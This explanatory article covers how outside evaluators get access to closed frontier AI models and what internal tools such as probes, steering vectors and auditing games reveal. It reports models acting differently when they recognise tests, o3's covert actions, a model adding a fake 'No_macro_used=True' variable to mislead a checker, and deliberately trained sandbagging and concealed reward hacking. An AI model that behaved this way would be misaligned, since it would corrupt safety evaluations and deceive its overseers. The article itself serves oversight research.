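# How outside researchers get access to closed frontier AI models and their internals

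## What access to a closed model can include

A closed model is an AI model whose developer does not release its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell their most capable models this way. They keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send text and get text back through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' own software send the requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own hardware, and inspect or change any of its internals.

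Most customers have no reason to care about the difference, but it matters a lot to people who want to check what a model can do or why it does it: academic researchers, government testing bodies, and the small firms and non-profits that test models for dangerous capabilities. They depend on whatever access the developer agrees to provide. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey and proposal with 48 authors, found that most outside evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users and only a few got early or privileged access.

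### One prompt through a language model

When a researcher types "The ship sailed into the", the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new lists, mixing information between positions in the text, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate values are the activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt, and they are discarded when the computation ends unless someone has written code to save them.

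After its last layer, the model produces a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, which can have a hundred thousand entries or more. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software raises the constant *e* to the power of each one and divides each result by the sum of the results. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 5 for "harbour", 4 for "bay" and 2 for "storm" give probabilities of roughly 70.5, 26 and 3.5 per cent. The software then draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

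Gradients are the rates at which an output or error changes as weights or activations change. They take a second calculation after that run, going backwards through the layers. In training, the developer's code takes a text whose next word it already has, say "harbour", and measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. In the toy case, a small rise in the logit for "harbour" lowers the error by about 0.295 per unit, while a small rise in the logit for "bay" or "storm" increases it by 0.26 or 0.035 per unit. The backward calculation then gives a rate for every activation and weight, and training shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A researcher can use the same calculation for other purposes, such as finding which change to a prompt would most weaken a refusal, but only if the developer lets her run it on its machines.

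Commercial APIs return the text a model generates, and some have offered a little more. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what developers have offered in the past: control over some of the sampling settings, further training on a customer's own examples, and log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. The list does not include activations, gradients or weights.

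### Four kinds of access

Researchers describe these differences with terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model generates before its answer) or with safeguards switched off. The basic method is sampling. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model gives a usable answer to a dangerous question can ask it a thousand times and count the usable answers. If there are ten, her estimate is 1 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half a per cent to nearly 2 per cent. She may use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow requests without the usual refusals, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. This is still black-box access, because she sees only the model's outputs.

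Grey-box access is limited access beyond outputs, such as log-probabilities, some activations or fine-tuning. When the answer is a single token, an evaluator can read a 1 per cent probability directly from the log-probabilities instead of estimating it from a thousand trials. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a new, usually small set of examples. Evaluators use it to look for abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. If a handful of examples brings an ability back, that is strong evidence that the model already had it. The researcher can do this without seeing the model's weights. She uploads the examples, the developer runs the training, and she queries the altered model.

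White-box access is full access to a model's activations, gradients and logits, with or without possession of the weights. It allows probing, in which a researcher records the activations while the model processes two sorts of prompt, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to tell from the activations alone which sort it was. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. From outputs alone, she can try to rule this out only by collecting conversations in which the model did not pander. If a probe cannot recover from the activations whether the user seemed conservative or liberal, she has stronger evidence that the model will not adjust its answers to the user's politics. This evidence is not conclusive, because the information might be present in a form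 that her probe cannot detect, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

The phrase "with or without possession" covers what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. An auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface that prevents copying the parameters. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditing techniques, this arrangement allows everything else that full white-box access allows, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. If they are right, a developer's refusal to hand over the weights is not in itself a reason to refuse research on activations.

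Outside-the-box access is access to training data, code, documents, logs or staff, rather than to the model itself. Inspecting training data can uncover harmful content, as when audits of widely used public datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. An auditor can also check whether the training data contains the questions in a test, in which case a high score means little. This kind of access does not substitute for the others, since interviewing engineers, for example, does not let an auditor examine the model's activations.

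### The same labels over different contents

The boundaries between these categories are not fully settled. Fine-tuning is the least settled, and three groups of specialists, with some authors in common, have classified it in three different ways.

| | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Grey-box | Grey-box | Grey-box |
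| Chain of thought | Not listed | Black-box | Grey-box |
| Helpful-only model | Not listed | Black-box | Outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box on custom data, white-box with a custom loss function | Outside-the-box |
| Training data | Outside-the-box | A separate dimension, "model information" | Outside-the-box |

A loss function is the formula for the error that training reduces. A researcher who can write her own has much more control over how the weights change than one who can only supply examples, which explains the split in the middle column. There are also reasons for the other placements of fine-tuning. It resembles white-box access because it alters the weights, but it also resembles a lesser form of access because the researcher sees only outputs. And a developer usually has to set it up specially, as it would a document review. Brundage and colleagues use more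 than one scheme within a single document. Their list of access types puts fine-tuning under "system access", with activations and weights, and their glossary counts training data as part of white-box access, although their access table puts it outside the box.

"Grey-box access", as Brundage and colleagues use the term, could mean reading the chain of thought and nothing else, which Charnock and colleagues would class as black-box. Anyone reading a developer's announcement or an evaluator's report can therefore learn much more from a list of what the evaluator received than from the label alone. The field does not yet have a shared taxonomy of access tiers, though the London defence think tank RUSI has recommended adopting one in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*.

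### From safe deployment to research access

Structured access is controlled use of a model through an interface, without access to its weights. It gives users more than a bare chat window but less than a download. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, developed the idea as a theory of how to deploy AI safely, with research as a largely secondary concern.

Shevlane started from the idea that a trained model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the file can copy, alter and share it, but someone who only uses the model through an interface cannot. Earlier debate had focused on which information to publish, a question Shevlane thought had no satisfactory answer for software with both good and bad uses. For example, the makers of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, worried about offensive replies, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users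 could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use it without restriction. An interface gives finer control to the developer, who can vet users, monitor what they do, limit the number of queries and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane called these use controls. He paired them with controls on modification and reproduction, since a user who can retrain or rebuild the model can remove the use controls. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users could reach only through a web page and an API.

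Shevlane's aside about research contains two proposals that have lasted. In one, an outside researcher uploads a tool that automates an interpretability analysis (a study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour), and the developer runs it on the model and sends back only the results. In the other, the developer gives approved researchers more access through the interface if they agree not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open whether such work could examine single neurons, or only the activations of whole layers, without revealing too much about the model.

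He also addressed the objection that structured access lets the developer decide who may do what. He answered that governments could require a minimum level of access for researchers, or that independent bodies could set the standard. Until one of them does so, a company that practises structured access also decides who may study its products, and how closely.

For *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) developed a taxonomy of access, reviewed which kinds earlier research had relied on, and interviewed AI researchers about what they needed. They found that lack of access frequently limits research, and that the access required varies greatly between research areas. They recommended a "research API" designed to give each project the least access that would suffice. The variation in needs makes it hard to serve all researchers with a single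 tier, even a generous one. For example, a team measuring how often a model repeats a falsehood may need only cheap queries and a model that doesn't change during the study, while a team studying where the falsehood comes from needs activations.

Access matters more in audits because other people rely on their conclusions. Casper and colleagues gave several reasons why black-box access is not enough for an audit. A model has so many possible inputs that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there are none. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it blocked a request. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. A model's explanation of its answer also tends not to match the process that produced it. They concluded that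 white-box and outside-the-box access allow far closer scrutiny, which later experiments on open models have tended to confirm, and that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had. The second conclusion holds even for a reader who rejects the first, and acting on it would require much less of developers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasizes its advantages. The results reflect how the system behaves in practice, the method works whatever the model's internal design, and the risks are smaller than with stronger forms of access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access. Its position is compatible with the view that such access is not enough, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. In a negotiation over a particular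 audit, however, the two positions can support opposing sides. A developer can argue that black-box results already reflect how the system behaves in practice and ask why the auditor needs more. The auditor can reply that testing a thousand prompts reveals little about how the model would respond to an untested one.

### Model access, information and time

By January 2026, evaluators commonly tested frontier models before release, but it was hard to describe what they had been given to work with. Charnock and colleagues proposed separating three dimensions. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. Model information covers training data, the configuration in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safety measures. The third dimension is the time an evaluator gets. They then grouped typical combinations into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which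 includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, training checkpoints, helpful-only variants, chain of thought, safety classifiers on or off | Standing instructions to the model, topics in and out of the training data, safety measures and how well the filters perform, statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
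| AL2 | Fine-tuning on custom data, log-probabilities, choice of sampling algorithm, responses of the safety classifiers | Tool and sampling settings, detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, custom loss functions, full access to the classifiers | Detailed breakdown of datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

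(A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training or release; safety classifiers are separate models that screen what goes in and what comes out.)

The labels in Charnock and colleagues' taxonomy don't always match the access listed under them. They describe AL2 as grey-box access, and their definition of grey-box includes some inner activations and logits, but the list for AL2 contains neither. An evaluator at AL2 could fine-tune the model and read log-probabilities but could not probe its activations, which become available only at AL3. In January 2026, they found no public evidence that any external evaluator had piloted this kind of white-box access on a closed model. The information column is also uneven. AL1 is labelled as providing "minimal" information, but it includes filter designs and performance figures that the taxonomy elsewhere rates as "substantial", and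 AL2 adds nothing on training data.

The three levels are meant to match three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is also the source of the 20 business days. In practice, access has been much shorter. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues judge that three weeks or less is usually too little time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, so evaluators fall back on basic prompting and public benchmarks and find the obvious problems.

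More access of one kind can partly make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities help an evaluator who has only a few days, because they reduce the number of samples she needs. But such substitution is quite limited. A backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may be very hard to find from outputs even for someone who has the complete training set, and extensive internal reports are not much use to a team with no time to read them.

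The similar-looking AI Assurance Levels from Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, and model access is only one factor. The second level of each scale involves grey-box access, but AL2 requires at least 20 business days with the model, whereas AAL-2 requires months, along with staff interviews and records of how the company made its decisions. White-box access starts at AAL-3, which they considered neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet.

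### Who qualifies, how deep the access goes, and who can rerun the work

Developers usually decide case by case who gets access beyond the ordinary API, under contracts whose terms are rarely public. If a developer admits only two chosen organisations, a university laboratory can't use that route, even if it has a better research idea.

Access also varies in depth, which can only be described by listing exactly what researchers were given. A company can announce "deep access" when it has provided documents, conversations with staff or a model without refusals, but none of these implies that anyone outside the company saw an activation or a gradient. If the announcement doesn't specify whether anyone did, the depth is unknown.

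Access also differs in whether another team could rerun the result. They would need the same checkpoint, the same settings and permission to use them, but the developer may already have replaced the model with a newer one. Charnock and colleagues therefore count continued access to superseded models among the conditions for independent replication.

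## What tests of model internals find that tests of outputs miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than a model's outputs, based mostly on the general limits of black-box testing. A more specific problem has since become pressing, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and some then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, whether or not the model mentions it in its text.

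### Why recognising a test distorts the result

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the situations it takes for tests and in 10 per cent of the others. If it recognises 80 per cent of an evaluator's tests, she will measure a rate of 3.6 per cent (0.8 × 2 plus 0.2 × 10). If it mistakes 10 per cent of real tasks for tests, the rate in real use will be 9.2 per cent. Running more tests would make her estimate more precise but wouldn't reduce this error of 5.6 percentage points. The error equals the difference between the proportions of tests and real tasks that the model takes for tests (0.7) times the difference between its two rates of rule-breaking (8 points). She can't determine either difference from the model's answers.

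Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' results on a safety test about respecting warnings with similar cases from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real ones, but success depended most on the aim their reasoning attributed to the test. Attempts that identified the right aim succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for attempts that mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen matched test cases to real ones only approximately,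 and six models is a small sample. Their comparison required OpenAI's usage logs, which count as outside-the-box access, but no activations.

An outsider can run a cruder check with outputs alone. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. It gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This measures how a model reacts when told it is being tested, but not how often it suspects a test unprompted.

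*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

### Editing o3's reasoning

One way to find out whether recognition changes behaviour is to alter the recognition and leave everything else alone. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI on o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They measured covert actions, in which a model secretly departs from what its developer or user wants. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results:

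| Change to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation-aware reasoning removed | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Evaluation-aware reasoning inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |

The experimenters had to edit o3's reasoning and have the model continue from the edited version. Sorting ordinary runs by whether o3 mentioned a test would not have shown whether that reasoning affected its behavior, since o3 might mention tests mostly in blatant scenarios where it would have behaved differently anyway. Telling the model that it isn't being tested is not a good substitute either, because it may not believe this. Standard black-box access doesn't let an evaluator rewrite the reasoning, even when she can read it.

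The two halves of the experiment support the same conclusion, although removal had nearly twice the effect of insertion, at 11 percentage points against 5.9. Apollo's account doesn't give the number of runs behind the percentages or explain why the two starting rates differ. The editing itself can also change the model's behavior, since the model has to continue from text it did not write.

Other models may not respond as o3 did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites the same effect of editing, but it also cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that test awareness affected models to different degrees and even in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do.

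Apollo presents the o3 result as part of a case for white-box access, but the experiment didn't use activations or gradients. On its own, the result supports a narrower demand, that evaluators be able to edit the model's reasoning. That access wouldn't cover anything the model recognizes but doesn't put into words.

### How a probe and a steering vector work

Researchers can use probes to check whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. To build a linear probe, the simplest kind, they write pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, one presenting it as a test and the other not. They run each prompt through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token as a list of thousands of numbers, *h*. They then subtract the average list for the other prompts from the average list for the test prompts to get a direction, *w*. To score a new prompt, they multiply each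 entry of its *h* by the matching entry of *w* and add up the products. If the total exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the prompt as a test.

With only two numbers per prompt, the averages might be (2, 0.5) for test prompts and (0.5, 1) for the others, so *w* is (1.5, −0.5). The point halfway between the averages scores 1.5, which can serve as the threshold. A new prompt with activations (1.8, 0.6) scores 2.4, so the probe flags it.

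*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception probes, uses both this method and logistic regression, which learns *w* from labelled examples instead of computing it from averages. Logistic regression gives the probability of deception as 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*s*</sup>), where *s* is the score plus a constant. Training adjusts *w* and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. With either method, the researcher should test the probe on examples it has not seen and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms on ordinary text.

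A steering vector uses the same kind of difference to change what the model does. While the model processes a prompt, the researcher's code replaces the activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and α sets the size and sign of the change. The later layers then compute from the altered activations. In the toy case, subtracting half of *w* from (1.8, 0.6) gives (1.05, 0.85), which scores 1.15 and falls below the threshold. If the model's behaviour changes more than it does with an unrelated vector, the researcher has evidence that this direction influences behaviour, which a probe alone can't provide.

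Researchers need permission to read a model's activations for probing and to change them for steering. Neither method needs gradients, so a developer could support both without granting full white-box access.

### Unspoken recognition in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes a search for unspoken evaluation awareness. The researchers started with transcripts from automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model through test scenarios. They removed any transcript whose scenario or instructions openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Their main tool was an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the model trained to describe the activations at a single token in plain language. They applied it to the colon after "Assistant", just before each response, and graded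 the descriptions for signs that the model took the exchange for a test.

The system card reports that, in the filtered transcripts, 83.0 per cent of turns (single responses) showed no evaluation awareness, 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 7.6 per cent showed some form of it. Apollo Research divides that 7.6 per cent into 6.5 per cent unverbalised and 0.8 per cent verbalised. The remaining 0.3 points are presumably turns in which both the text and the activations showed signs of awareness. If so, someone reading only the text would have caught about one aware turn in seven.

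Unverbalised awareness of being tested looks more common when counted by conversation than by turn, and Anthropic found it in 28.7 per cent of conversations. The researchers also ran the same search on 465 transcripts of real internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Only seven of about 2,700 turns showed unverbalised awareness, and none showed verbalised awareness. This makes it less likely that the verbalizer produces signs of test awareness whatever the transcript, although Anthropic cautions that false positives might be more common in high-stakes use.

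In one scenario, a simulated user asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium on a darknet marketplace. The model refused and discussed nuclear proliferation without mentioning a test, but the verbalizer described the exchange as a safety evaluation. In a case from training, the model was told not to use macros. It used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. The variable was visible in the output, but the verbalizer's descriptions referred to misleading a checker. Anthropic did not test whether this apparent reasoning about a grader caused the behaviour.

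The verbalizer can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens. Anthropic also built a probe from contrasting prompts, but found it somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. No one has an independent record of what the model recognised to settle the disagreement, so the true rate is uncertain, and the 6.5 per cent is best read as the verbalizer's estimate.

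Then there is the question of whether this recognition matters. Anthropic found no obvious difference in alignment scores between scenarios that provoked a lot of unspoken awareness and the rest. Its steering experiments, on an early version of the model, did find an effect. The researchers built three vectors from matched prompts:

- an agent recognises a test, or doesn't;
- someone is monitoring the outputs, or no one is;
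- an agent behaves differently when observed, or when unobserved.

The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, scaled to a tenth of the average activation size in the middle layer. Much stronger steering would have produced garbled or otherwise strange outputs. As controls, they steered with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the audits and reduced how often the model mentioned a test. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even when steered, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

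These results suggest that ordinary tests somewhat underestimate the model's willingness to help with misuse. But Anthropic had already raised the possibility, in a passage about Opus 4.6 quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. If so, suppressing the idea would make the model worse at this, and the steered behaviour would not show how it acts in real use. In the same experiments on Opus 4.6, steering reduced the model's spoken awareness of being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness, so a transcript that no longer mentions a test doesn't prove that the steering worked.

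Steering has a firmer basis when researchers know what result it should produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. No one has a known result to check against when test awareness arises on its own. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that what models represent internally, what they say and how they respond to steering don't always match. An evaluator who measures one of these therefore can't infer the other two.

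Anthropic's later reporting also measures evaluation awareness more fully than its effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 43 per cent of audit transcripts at 6 or higher on a ten-point scale of evaluation awareness, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. A score of 6 means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. Cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The 43 per cent isn't comparable with the 6.5 per cent for Mythos Preview, which is a share of turns rather than transcripts and uses a different criterion.

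### Auditing games with hidden objectives and hidden abilities

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret, and other teams, who don't know the secret, try to find it. Their findings can then be checked against a known answer. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the secret was an objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The developers had also trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

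The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth had only an API. This is limited evidence that deeper access helps. Because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, the game doesn't show how much the activations and the training data each contributed. That team's failure might also be partly due to skill or luck.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people made five variants of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Two sandbagged, performing worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, which the referee could use to verify the hidden ability. Each of these two had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password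 on at least one task. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

In the first phase, a blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The probes were more effective than black-box methods because they correctly detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms over the odd habits, and the blue team found their readings hard to calibrate and didn't know how far to trust them.

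In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models. This exposed the sandbagging model that the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of five models correctly, partly because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. Fine-tuning, which requires only grey-box access, was the most effective detection method in the game.

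The game had only one blue team and a handful of models, too few to estimate detection rates reliably. The red team also trained the models directly to underperform, and sandbagging that arises without such training might be easier or harder to catch. Even so, Taylor and colleagues showed that an auditor with access to a model's activations can still do badly at detecting sandbagging.

### AuditBench and the trouble with extra tools

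Human auditing games are hard to repeat because a team that knows the secret can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the humans with an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested it on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted the behaviours using either example conversations or invented documents that described them, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator made 16 attempts for each model and set of tools. It could offer ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was correct.

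| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | Has the model continue raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Adds a vector built from honest and dishonest responses | 22.3% |

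"Assisted" means that a second model wrote a varied set of inputs. Without that help, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. Much of the gain therefore came from using the techniques well.

The five tools that used activations helped mainly on the easiest models, which were trained on invented documents and had the weaker of the two defences against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger defence, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

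Individual cases were more encouraging. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, an investigator that could only chat with it succeeded in one of 16 attempts. Access to a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, raised that to eight. But the investigator succeeded 15 times with assisted prefilling, which doesn't require access to activations.

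Some tools made the investigator less successful because they produced misleading evidence. A model under honesty steering often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them. Extra black-box evidence could also distract the investigator. When it received summaries from Petri, an automated tool for testing models in conversation, its success rate fell to 30.9 per cent.

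AuditBench is good evidence that access to internals doesn't automatically improve an audit, but weaker evidence of how much it could. A human specialist might use a noisy tool better than Claude Haiku 4.5 does, and better tools may be developed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that investigators using their method, which translates activations into text, beat the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark. The winning tools in AuditBench also need more access than an ordinary chat window gives. A developer that offers only a chat window would rule out both raw text completion and probes.

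### How far to trust a probe

Probes can catch misbehaviour that a reader of the transcript misses. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with language models that monitored an agent's text for sabotage and deception. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the best probe flagged more of the steps after misbehaviour began than the text monitor did. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points on the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

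A probe with a high overall score can still miss many positive cases, however, when its false-positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 would be perfect. The probe caught only 56.8 per cent of the positive cases at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent on neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. Even the stricter setting would produce about 100 false alarms in 10,000 neutral turns.

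The researchers tested the probe on transcripts from Gemini, Google's closed model, but took the activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed them. So the probe detected signs of falsification in Gemini's text without access to Gemini's internals. That may be enough for some monitoring purposes, but it can't reveal a belief or intention that is present in Gemini's activations but not in its text.

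It is also hard to know what a probe has learned. If all the deceptive examples in its training set are also role-play, it may learn to detect role-play instead of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes and found that the training data for some supposed deception probes had effectively made them lie detectors. Deception is broader than lying, since a person can deceive without saying anything false. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of contrasting instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in probe performance. They recommend matching probes to specific kinds of deception, which requires the evaluator to know what kind to look for.

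### Apollo Research's case for access parity

Apollo Research, which worked inside OpenAI in 2026 under a pilot programme, published a proposal with the organisation AVERI that May for what outside evaluators should receive. At minimum, they should have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. If a developer uses steering in its own tests to make the model less aware that it is being evaluated, outsiders should get an equivalent. More generally, Apollo calls for "access parity", meaning that outsiders should have access functionally equivalent to that of the developer's own evaluators unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

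Apollo argues that safety training can suppress the expression of a bad goal without removing what underlies it, and that activations are harder to disguise than outputs. It also argues that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it tests models for developers and would itself receive the access.

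The assumption about evaluation awareness is stronger than the evidence supports. Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview had limited effects on deception, the area Apollo specialises in, and the OpenAI study found that models behaved worse in a test than in real use. The claim that activations are harder to disguise than outputs is plausible, but AISI's red team disrupted probes using habits as superficial as double negatives.

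The case for parity doesn't depend on those claims. An outsider who has only transcripts can't check a published figure like 6.5 per cent. Being able to check matters more because the tools are weak, and a noisy probe or a badly chosen vector can mislead a developer as easily as anyone else. But if the developer's own evaluators used no activations, parity alone wouldn't entitle outsiders to them, which is why Apollo also proposes a minimum level of access.

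It is harder to decide what counts as equivalent. Apollo's "steerable endpoint" could be little more than a switch that turns down evaluation awareness using a vector the developer built. Anthropic found that steering can have surprising effects. In one case, Mythos Preview was hunting for credentials, and both suppressing and moderately amplifying a feature for unsafe code reduced this behaviour. With the feature suppressed, the model didn't consider the unsafe route, and with it amplified, the model refused the task. An evaluator who only had the switch could mistake a side effect for a finding. To check, she would need to build her own vectors, vary their strength and run unrelated ones as controls. To measure how often a probe raises false alarms, she would also need enough ordinary conversations, which are in the developer's logs.

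## Application programmes for API credits and early access

Apollo Research can argue for access to activations directly with the developers it works with, but an academic without such contacts has to start with programmes that accept applications from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for people who want to study their models. Both programmes give API credits, which are prepaid use of the models, but neither gives access beyond what any customer can buy.

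### Free credits from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI reopened a revised version of its Researcher Access Program in February 2025. The programme supports work on responsible deployment, reducing risks and the effects of AI on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need a current affiliation with a university or other research organisation, and non-profits that do research can apply. Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program covers a narrower range of subjects, but Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) doesn't list an affiliation among the conditions, so an independent researcher may have a better chance there.

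| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Responsible deployment, risks, social effects | AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
| Countries | Those where OpenAI supports its API | Those where Claude is officially available |
| Grant | Up to $1,000 | $1,000, more in rare cases |
| Reviews | March, June, September, December | First Monday of each month |
| Expiry | After one year | None listed |
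| Models | Any public model | Standard public models |
| Publication terms | OpenAI's sharing and publication policy, which applicants should read first | None listed |

A researcher who just misses OpenAI's March review has to wait until June, and OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* says the credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, so she might start work in July or August. With Anthropic she would wait at most five weeks for a review, but she would hear nothing if it turned her down. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month and doesn't explain its rejections. In either case she can buy credits and start while she waits.

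A grant of OpenAI API credits doesn't raise the limit on how many requests a researcher can send. She has to ask OpenAI for a higher limit separately, and if she is on the free tier, she has to register a payment card first. If she moves to another university, she can't take the credits with her and has to apply again.

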